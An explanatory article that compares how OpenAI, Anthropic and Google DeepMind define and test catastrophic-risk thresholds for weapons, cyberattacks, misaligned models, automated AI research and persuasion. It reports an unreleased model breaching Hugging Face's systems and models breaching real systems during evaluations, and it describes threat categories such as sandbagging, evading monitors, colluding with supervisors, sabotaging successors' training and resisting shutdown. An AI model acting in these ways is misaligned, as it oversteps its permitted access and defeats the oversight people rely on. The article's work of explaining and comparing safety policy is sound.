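# Catastrophic-risk categories for frontier AI models: how cyber, biological and self-improvement capabilities are evaluated

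## What question does a catastrophic-risk evaluation answer?

A catastrophic-risk evaluation is a set of tests that an AI developer runs on a new model to find out whether it could contribute to harm on an extreme scale. The tests mainly cover biological and chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI research that speeds itself up beyond human oversight. Developers run them on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to safety* uses the term "frontier models" for the company's own most powerful foundation models.

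Each developer sets out in a safety framework which severe dangers it tests for and how it responds to the results. OpenAI (ChatGPT) publishes the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic (Claude) the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, and GovAI describes them in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union. Developers usually report the test results in a system card, which they publish with the model.

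### Why a few harms get separate treatment

Catastrophic-risk evaluations don't cover most of what can go wrong with a chatbot. Developers handle fraud, abusive content and bad medical advice separately, as ordinary product safety. Anthropic covers these in its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, and OpenAI in what it calls its wider safety stack. OpenAI says it set a high bar for its framework so that the gravest risks get effort in proportion to their size, because a list of every risk would dilute that effort.

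Catastrophic risks also differ from ordinary product risks in how a company can learn about them. Product safety depends heavily on experience, with engineers fixing problems after users complain and investigators find a pattern. That works badly for a harm whose first occurrence kills thousands of people. OpenAI acknowledges this, writing that past deployments inform it about existing risks, while new ones may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". Developers therefore have to predict from tests what they would otherwise learn from incidents, which causes much of the field's difficulty.

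### How severe a harm must be to count

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that closed a region's hospitals for a week and led to two hundred deaths would not qualify unless it also gravely injured thousands of people or did economic damage on that scale. The definition comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). An earlier version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same dollar figure but referred to "many individuals" instead of thousands, and it explicitly included existential risk.

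Anthropic does not set a general numerical threshold for catastrophic risk. It uses the term in its ordinary sense, for the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it specifies events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which killed millions. Anthropic's threshold therefore looks considerably higher than OpenAI's, but it is hard to say by how much because examples do not set a lower limit. A numerical threshold lets outsiders check a claim after the event. It helps less beforehand, because nobody can forecast the toll of an unprecedented attack to within a factor of ten.

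Laws have added another threshold for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company meets Californian and European rules, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That damage threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in the company's own standard. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic also keeps a statutory definition out of its policy and addresses the legal thresholds elsewhere. A statement that a model poses no "catastrophic risk" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on which document defines the term.

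### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a competent person can get a model to do. Propensity is what the model tends to do of its own accord. Safeguards are the measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, including refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, limits on access, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Risk is the harm to expect with safeguards in place, based on how likely the harm is and how large it would be.

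How much propensity matters depends on whether the harm would come from a malicious user or from a misaligned model acting autonomously. OpenAI plans for the two separately. A malicious user supplies the intent, so the model's inclination to refuse is one safeguard among several, and OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses to measure its underlying ability. A misaligned model may cause harm that no human intended, so its tendencies matter as well as its abilities. Anthropic expects that a developer can at first argue that its models are unable to carry out serious sabotage. As that becomes harder to maintain, the argument must include monitoring, restrictions on what the models can access, and evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive. This evidence may be unreliable, because a model that detects a test may behave differently during it.

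A model can also be very capable without posing a high risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July 2026 was low. METR still thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. More generally, Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them.

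The tests directly measure capability. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a developer judges that a model raises the risk of severe harm enough to require stronger safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures". The question an evaluation answers is therefore whether the model could add substantially to the chance of severe harm if there were no safeguards. Whether the safeguards are sufficient is a separate question that requires its own evidence.

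### One model from threat model to release

In a hypothetical example, a company is about to train a model called Heron and roughly follows the procedure OpenAI describes.

A catastrophic-risk evaluation starts with a threat model, a specific account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and how a model would help. For example, a small criminal group might want to disable the computer systems of hundreds of hospitals at once. The group has too few skilled people to attack more than a handful, and a capable model could do the work of the people the group lacks. Parts of this threat model are based on past attacks on hospitals and what investigators learned about the groups behind them. But we can only infer that skill is the bottleneck and how many people would die, since no attack on that scale has taken place.

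Next the company writes down a threshold. Heron crosses it if a small group without specialists could use the model to do what now takes a large, expert team. The threshold is defined by uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. The company has to decide what those other tools are. For known biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021. For novel ones, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The year is fixed because, if the company measured Heron against last year's model, each release might show only a small step, and a long series of small steps could pass without anyone raising an alarm. No observation determines where the threshold should be, so the company chooses it with advice from experts.

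The company cannot stage the event that the threshold describes, so it needs a proxy. Its engineers build 100 practice exercises on isolated computers and decide beforehand to treat 60 solved exercises as a warning. OpenAI calls such automated tests scalable evaluations and the preset score an indicative threshold. Fixing the score early makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, but the company is still assuming that the exercises resemble the hospitals.

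A version of Heron with its refusals removed solves 68 of the 100 exercises, using certain tools and a certain number of attempts. This is the most solid observation in the procedure, but it applies only to those exercises and conditions. Another team with better tools might get the same model to solve 80, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability.

A low score can also support a firmer conclusion than a high one. If Heron had solved only five exercises, the company could have argued that the model was well below the threshold, because real hospital networks are harder than the exercises. This argument would hold only if the testers had made a serious effort to draw out the model's ability. The 68 is weaker evidence that Heron has reached the threshold, because the exercises have no defenders and each has a known solution. OpenAI acknowledges that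 some of its own tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

People therefore review the score. At OpenAI, it goes into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study. Heron's reviewers ask for deeper study. Outside specialists then test the model against a replica of a hospital network with defenders on duty, and it succeeds in two of five trials. The reviewers disagree about whether this is enough to replace an expert team. Since they cannot rule it out, they treat the threshold as crossed. OpenAI says it has resolved such doubts the same way, even without direct evidence that a model had reached the new level.

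Companies use considerable discretion in deciding whether a model has reached a risk threshold. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra *might* reach Critical, the higher of the company's two thresholds, in cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that it now believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

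Heron's developer now has to show that its safeguards are good enough. For each route to the harm, the developer names a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and a level it must reach. Hired testers make 1,000 attempts to get forbidden help out of Heron. Twelve succeed, but monitoring catches nine in time to stop them, which leaves three. These counts are observations, but the residual risk, the risk left over after the safeguards, is again an inference, because it depends on how many criminal groups would try, how often each could try again, and whether they would be more inventive than the testers. A rate of three in a thousand is reassuring if an attacker gets one attempt but alarming if he gets ten thousand. There is also no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this complaint about OpenAI's safeguards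 against misuse, saying that the directions are fine but that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

The last step is to decide what risk to accept, which no test can settle. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. They consider whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the company commits to explaining whether the benefits justify the risks it has identified. The two approaches could lead to different decisions about Heron, because Anthropic's also considers benefits and Heron might greatly help the people who defend hospital networks. In the example, Heron's developer gives the full model only to verified security teams, releases a more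 restricted version to everyone else, and publishes a system card. Anthropic would also cover the model in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months to explain how capabilities, threat models and safeguards combine into an overall level of risk.

In practice, a model goes through more than one safety review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one before a research model is released to employees and another before it is released to outside customers. The company held back one model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Evidence also keeps coming in after release, when Heron's developer first sees what real attackers attempt. If the safeguards perform worse against these attackers than against the hired testers, the developer has to revisit its estimate of the residual risk.

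## Which dangers does each developer track, and where does it draw the lines?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. They differ on the rest. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI's main framework has none for misaligned models, and only Google DeepMind has one for manipulation.

The companies also arrange their thresholds differently. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High threshold, at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, at which it could open unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels,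 for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic has no general scale. Its policy lists four thresholds, two of which cover chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones).

The three companies' current thresholds, in shortened wording, are:

| Danger | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
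|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | **High:** gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. | **CB-1:** significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. **CB-2:** lets a well-resourced team design and deploy a novel weapon without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. | **Tracked:** gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm. **Critical Capability Level:** gives the same actors uplift that adds expected harm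 on a severe scale. Both levels also cover nuclear and radiological weapons. |
| Cyberattacks | **High:** removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. **Critical:** finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. | None | **Critical Capability Level:** gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
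| Misaligned models | None in the Preparedness Framework's tracked categories | Systems with heavy reliance on them, extensive access and moderate capacity for subterfuge, which could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. | **Tracked:** enough stealth and awareness of its situation that, without mitigations, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. |
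| Automated AI research | **High:** equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. **Critical:** fully automated AI research. | Replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerates AI progress. | **Acceleration level:** its use has substantially accelerated AI progress. **Automation level:** can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. |
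| Manipulation | None in the Preparedness Framework's tracked categories | None | **Critical Capability Level (exploratory):** can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale. |

OpenAI's column is the most likely to change soon. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company is rewriting its framework, which largely dates from 2023, as its models approach or cross the framework's thresholds. But OpenAI still used the existing Critical threshold to classify Astra in September 2026.

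### Chemical and biological weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic assume nearly the same attacker in their lower thresholds. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Google DeepMind describes its attacker by resources and specifies no level of training. A chemistry graduate with a small budget fits all three descriptions, but a microbiologist with a doctorate and the same budget fits only Google DeepMind's.

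The thresholds also cover different parts of an attack. OpenAI's High threshold covers creating a weapon. Anthropic's CB-1 covers both making or obtaining one and deploying it, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. If a model helped chemistry graduates make a toxic agent but gave them no useful help with spreading it, it would cross High on the wording alone, but Anthropic could argue that it was still below CB-1.

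All these thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", and the companies give limited guidance on what they mean. The best guide to OpenAI's High threshold is the company's Frontier Governance Framework, which sorts models into three tiers and describes the middle one in the wording of High. Its examples for the lowest tier include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and help with common failures, so a model can write out a laboratory procedure and still be below High. A model reaches the middle tier when its help resembles direct contact with a subject expert, would be hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals, and lets the user fix problems successfully.

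Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to check from outside. It depends on "additional expected harm", which combines the likelihood of an attack with the damage it would do. The company estimates this harm in "reference scenarios" that the framework does not describe, and the framework puts no number on "severe" or "significant". But expected harm is what ultimately matters, and a threshold based on it can cover an unusual attacker or method that a more specific description would miss.

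Google DeepMind's lower and upper thresholds assume the same attacker and differ only in the size of the harm. The company therefore has no separate threshold for novel weapons, and a new pathogen counts the same as an old one if the expected harm is equal. OpenAI and Anthropic change both the person using the model and the weapon, from novices with known weapons at the lower threshold to skilled people with novel ones at the upper.

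OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's CB-2 both concern novel weapons on the scale of a pandemic. OpenAI's benchmark is a new agent comparable to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Class A agents, which combine high mortality with easy transmission. OpenAI says such an agent could cause millions of deaths. But the two companies assume different users. OpenAI refers to "an expert" without defining the term. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Without the model, the team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model has to make up for that missing specialist throughout the process, from designing the agent to testing, formulating and spreading it. A model that helped one of those specialists design a new pathogen could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without meeting Anthropic's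 test, which is whether the model can replace the specialist.

A model also crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. The biological agent doesn't have to be new in this case, because OpenAI includes any "regulated" biological threat. Anthropic has no equivalent threshold for a model working alone.

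The choice of baseline year would decide the outcome only if a new model were not much better than the models of 2023. Google DeepMind measures uplift in all its misuse domains against a world without generative AI, which is close to OpenAI's baseline of 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic's example baseline for novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023, is slightly higher because those models already gave some help. If 5% of people could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 8% with a model from 2023 and 30% with a new one, the uplift would be 25 percentage points on OpenAI's baseline and 22 on Anthropic's. The lack of any stated baseline for OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 is a larger problem.

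### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity concerns how many attacks a group can carry out. Many attacks need skilled people to find a way into each target and work through its network, which limits that number. A model reaches High if it removes this limit, either by running whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the search for vulnerabilities that attackers can use. OpenAI is concerned that this could upset the balance between attackers and defenders even if every attack used familiar methods.

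The Critical threshold adds harder targets, new methods and less human involvement. A model can reach it by finding zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers) and turning them into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems. It can also reach it by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack when a person supplies only the overall goal. OpenAI says novel operations are generally the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. It also says a model that could exploit all software might let a single actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

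Neither threshold specifies an attacker, which makes them hard to compare with OpenAI's thresholds for biology. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework partly addresses this. Its middle tier for cyberattacks repeats the wording of High but specifies substantial uplift to "small organizations", and it adds examples, such as running a long campaign without detection and showing some technical novelty in finding vulnerabilities. The top tier repeats Critical and specifies no attacker, perhaps because the model would need so little help from one.

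OpenAI has rated one model, Astra, Critical, and its public explanation was slightly looser than the threshold. OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold requires the model to work without human intervention and to produce exploits of all severity levels. A model that needed a person to step in twice during a week-long operation could fit OpenAI's explanation but would not meet the threshold. OpenAI may have been paraphrasing for a general audience, but if it applies the looser reading in practice, models will reach Critical sooner than the framework suggests.

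Google DeepMind defines its cyberattack threshold in a single sentence that does not specify an attacker or type of target, or require the model to act alone. A model that only advised human hackers could cross the threshold if they then did enough additional damage. The company has no lower Tracked Capability Level for cyberattacks, although it says it may add levels in other domains. It sets an internal "alert threshold" slightly below each Critical Capability Level to flag models whose successors might cross that level before the next full assessment.

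### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, and the policy gives no reason for this. The closest it comes is a general statement that Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. This suggests that the company ranks cyberattacks below the four dangers it lists, but Anthropic doesn't argue for that ranking.

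Cyber risks could plausibly be ranked lower. The policy is meant for harms on the most extreme scale, and a cyberattack is less likely than an engineered pandemic to kill millions of people. Defenders can also use AI, and Google DeepMind cites automated cyber-defence and social adaptation as reasons not to recommend costlier security for models that reach its cyber threshold. But OpenAI's point about military and industrial systems counts against a lower ranking, because a single break-in there could have physical consequences that a software update would not undo.

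An earlier version of Anthropic's policy singled out cyberattacks. In 2024, the company wrote that cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. In 2026, Anthropic said that its models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, the Free Press Journal reports.

The current policy covers some cyber risks indirectly. If a model broke into computer systems on its own initiative, the threshold for misaligned systems could apply. Anthropic also recommends that once a model can automate research, a developer should be able to argue that no user, including a team backed by a leading state, has become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm with it. That would include harm through a cyberattack. But a model could become extremely good at hacking long before it could replace Anthropic's researchers.

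Two other kinds of Anthropic document could cover cyberattacks. Its Risk Reports must discuss at least the four dangers in the policy, but the company can add others. Anthropic also has separate compliance frameworks for its legal obligations. OpenAI's equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework, includes cyberattacks among its risk categories, so Anthropic's formal commitments on cyberattacks are probably in its own compliance frameworks.

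The missing row matters because a threshold is a promise that a company makes before it knows the result. When OpenAI found that Astra was unusually good at hacking, outsiders could compare the company's response with what it had written in April 2025. Anthropic's policy has no comparable threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic may respond to a model like Astra as strongly as OpenAI did, or more strongly, but it would be deciding after it already had a finished model to sell.

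### Misaligned models

The concern here is the model itself, whereas with weapons and cyberattacks it is usually a person who misuses a model. There is therefore no attacker whose skill or budget a company could specify, and the risk depends on what the model can do without anyone noticing and how much access people have given it.

Anthropic considers both capability and usage, and its table is headed "capability or usage threshold". The row covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and conceal what they are doing. The company expects such systems to appear first inside AI developers, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with evidence about the successors' safety. The same model could therefore cross the threshold at a company that lets it write and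 run training code, but not at one that uses it only to answer customers' questions.

Google DeepMind bases its misalignment threshold mainly on what the model can do. The company looks for situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model is running in, and for stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. It treats this threshold as a Tracked Capability Level, the point where misalignment risks may begin. It thinks those risks may become severe later, at the thresholds for automated research.

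Both companies set this threshold according to what they cannot exclude. Anthropic's applies once it is "plausible" that the systems could carry out sabotage with grave long-term effects, and Google DeepMind's applies once the company "cannot rule out" a significant loss of human control. These conditions are much easier to meet than the ones for weapons, which require a model to provide real help. A model could meet them without ever having done anything wrong. That seems reasonable, because a lack of visible misconduct is weak evidence that a model is safe if the model can hide its misconduct.

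OpenAI spreads the subject over several places. The Preparedness Framework lists related abilities as "research categories", which the company studies without setting thresholds. They include acting over long periods without direction, undermining safeguards, surviving and replicating without human help, and sandbagging, which means performing worse in a test than the model could. The Frontier Governance Framework does set thresholds, in three tiers for loss of control:

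- A model in the lowest tier completes complex tasks reliably, but it deceives only in narrow situations where someone has strongly prompted it to.
- In the middle tier, it works at about the level of a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning.
- In the top tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

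OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement. The middle tier appears considerably more demanding than Google DeepMind's threshold. It requires a model to defeat a variety of evaluation methods, while getting around basic oversight is enough to reach Google DeepMind's threshold.

When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. A model skilled at hacking could escape the isolated environments and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category with this effect, and its author is moderately worried about the thresholds, "especially for cyber". If the cyber threshold is too high, the protection against misalignment also comes too late. A partial remedy, which OpenAI lists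 as a potential response to long-range autonomy, is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that reaches High or Critical in any category.

OpenAI has since adopted safeguards that go beyond its written thresholds. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, trains its frontier models without live internet access, and monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. It describes these as general requirements for frontier models and does not tie them to a particular score or tier. This avoids the risk of a threshold triggering safeguards too late, but it also gives outsiders fewer specific commitments to hold the company to.

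### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a company tests a model called Kestrel on a known dangerous pathogen. With Kestrel's help, a trained microbiologist working alone on a small budget can do in four months what would otherwise take her two years. People with only a basic science degree fail with or without the model.

Kestrel does not reach High at OpenAI, because novices get no useful help. It doesn't reach Critical either, because the pathogen is not new and a human does the laboratory work. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework puts a model that only "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest tier. Kestrel is also below both of Anthropic's thresholds, since CB-1 concerns people with basic training and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. At Google DeepMind, however, the microbiologist counts as an actor with low resources. The company would have to estimate how many people like her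 might attempt an attack and how much harm they would do. Depending on those estimates, Kestrel could reach the Tracked Capability Level, the Critical Capability Level or neither.

Suppose engineers connect Kestrel to an automated laboratory, and it produces the same pathogen from start to finish without human intervention. At OpenAI, the model would go straight to Critical, the highest threshold for biology, because a regulated pathogen is enough. At Anthropic, it might cross CB-1, the lower threshold, if people with basic training could use the system to make and deploy a weapon. It would not cross CB-2, because the weapon isn't new.

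Finally, suppose Kestrel also matches Astra at hacking. OpenAI would classify it as Critical in cybersecurity, and Google DeepMind would probably conclude that it had reached the Critical Capability Level for cyberattacks. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking ability. But if Anthropic gave Kestrel broad access to its own training systems, the model's hacking skill could help it carry out sabotage there unnoticed, and it could cross Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no tracked threshold of that kind.

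## How does a danger get onto the list, and what is left off?

OpenAI publishes the criteria it uses to decide which dangers to track. If a danger meets all five, the company makes it a Tracked Category, tests for it before each major release and prepares safeguards for the point where a model crosses a threshold. If it falls short, OpenAI can put it on a second list, of Research Categories, or leave it out of the framework altogether. OpenAI drew partly on a similar framework from Meta and defines the criteria roughly as follows:

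- A risk is *plausible* if there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- It is *measurable* if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- It is *severe* if a plausible threat model ends in harm on the scale that OpenAI counts as severe, such as thousands of deaths.
- It is *net new* if nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, using tools such as those of 2021. A difference in scale, cost or type of attacker is enough to make an outcome new.
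- It is *instantaneous or irremediable* if people feel the harm at once, or if it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

The first and third criteria overlap, since both require a believable route to mass harm. The fourth excludes less than it seems to, because a familiar kind of attack can still count as new. Criminals were shutting down hospital computers before 2021, but three amateurs could not have done it to two hundred hospitals at once. Which risks get onto the list therefore depends largely on whether OpenAI can measure them, how severe it requires the harm to be, and whether that harm would be sudden or beyond repair.

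### The dangers that pass

Biological weapons meet all five criteria. A model could plausibly help a novice make a known pathogen. OpenAI can test for this with questions that follow the five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, including how to fix laboratory processes that go wrong. Such a weapon could kill millions of people. OpenAI assumes that novices could not have made one with the tools of 2021, and a pathogen that spreads easily is very hard to contain once released.

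The case for listing chemical weapons is weaker. A toxic gas does not pass from person to person, which limits the damage from one release, and OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe. It therefore prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. These tests could miss the chemical risk from a model that is much better at chemistry than at biology.

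Self-improvement fits the criteria least well. OpenAI calls the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and describes it as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". But faster research would not kill anyone directly. The harm would come from what the resulting models did, which OpenAI says is hard to predict. The list is also meant for measurable dangers, and this one is hard to track. It is still worth including because a company that lost oversight of its own research could miss every other danger too. OpenAI evidently uses some judgement in applying the criteria, which matters for the dangers it left off.

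### Persuasion

OpenAI's first list, from December 2023, included persuasion. OpenAI defined the risk by how well a model could persuade people at scale and at almost no cost. A model reached Medium if it was as persuasive as a typical opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. It reached High if it had the influence of a "country-wide change agent", which could dramatically affect elections. It reached Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI thought would make it a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

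OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. According to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now deals with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI says it made the change because persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria, which are meant for severe harms, and because it believes many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It mentions its support for technical standards and state laws that help people tell where content came from.

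OpenAI does not say which criteria persuasion fails. It is unlikely to fail on measurability, because OpenAI had already been rating its models on persuasion. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, point out that OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium on persuasion and released it. The risk is probably net new as well, because governments could always hire propagandists, but not millions of them for almost nothing.

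Persuasion is more likely to fail the severity criterion. A model could swing a national election without killing anyone or destroying any property, so the result would not count as severe harm, however much it damaged the country. Persuasion also fits the last criterion poorly, because false beliefs usually spread over weeks or months and people can sometimes correct them.

This reasoning works for a model at Medium but is much weaker for one at the old Critical threshold. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything might start a war, or persuade a laboratory worker to hand over a dangerous pathogen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses that threshold in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but says that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He also objects that persuasion is no longer even a Research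 Category, which seems the stronger complaint. If OpenAI thinks models are far from Critical, it has a reason to stop testing every release for persuasion, but the research list exists for dangers that may matter later.

Parts of the old category now appear elsewhere in the framework. In 2023 it included tests for deception and for social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). OpenAI now mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards, both of which are on the research list. Mass persuasion of the public no longer has a place in the framework.

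Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. The company based the level on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people, and it plans further work on measuring the risk. It listed the danger while the measurement was still immature, and it labels the level exploratory.

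The two companies also seem to disagree about the facts. Google DeepMind's threshold counts only severe harm, so the company must think manipulation could plausibly cause it. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement. If a model persuaded people better than skilled human campaigners do, it would exceed OpenAI's old Medium level, and persuasion would look even more measurable than it did in 2023. But changing people's minds in an experiment is several steps away from causing thousands of deaths, and the argument for leaving persuasion out depends mostly on those steps.

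### Nuclear and radiological weapons

In 2023 OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological weapons in the same category as chemical and biological ones. It moved them to the research list in 2025. It explains that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but that building a working weapon also takes extensive classified knowledge, fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction) and specialised equipment. It concludes that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

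The physical barriers make the threat less plausible, because a model cannot supply plutonium. Secrecy makes it hard for OpenAI to write a test, because the company isn't allowed to know the right answers, but it doesn't reduce the danger. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests how well they do so. Those tests give little evidence of how much a model could help someone who got past the refusals.

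OpenAI's reasons apply less well to radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so need no fissile material. OpenAI barely discusses these weapons, though it does say that nuclear risks are probably much more severe and that it will give them priority. Perhaps it doubts that a radiological attack would kill thousands of people, but it doesn't say so. Google DeepMind still includes both nuclear and radiological weapons in its thresholds.

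### The rest of the research list

OpenAI puts a capability on the research list either because the company needs to understand the threat better before it can measure it rigorously, or because the capability does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers.

Autonomous replication and adaptation means that a model can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running, while committing crimes that add up to severe harm. In 2023 OpenAI tracked this as part of "model autonomy" and would have rated a model Critical if it could profitably survive and replicate with minimal human instruction. In 2025 the company split up that category. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category and moved replication to the research list because the threat models were not mature enough. It plans to track replication again if the danger grows. The definition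 excludes any model that relies on an ability OpenAI already tracks, so a model that spread by hacking would count under cybersecurity.

Long-range autonomy came from the same split. A model meets the definition only if it can carry out a complete threat at the High level, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are on the list mainly because they would weaken other protections. If a model underperforms in tests, OpenAI plans either to find a testing method that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Undermining safeguards includes colluding with the AI systems that supervise a model, or planting weaknesses in safety code. If OpenAI found such behaviour in a model that had reached High or Critical, it would require safeguards that work despite it. For both categories, OpenAI considers whether a model tends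 to behave this way as well as whether it can.

OpenAI commits to much less for a danger on its research list than for one on its main list. For the research list, it promises to develop threat models and tests and to share summaries where feasible, but it does not promise to test every major release or to have safeguards ready by a certain point.

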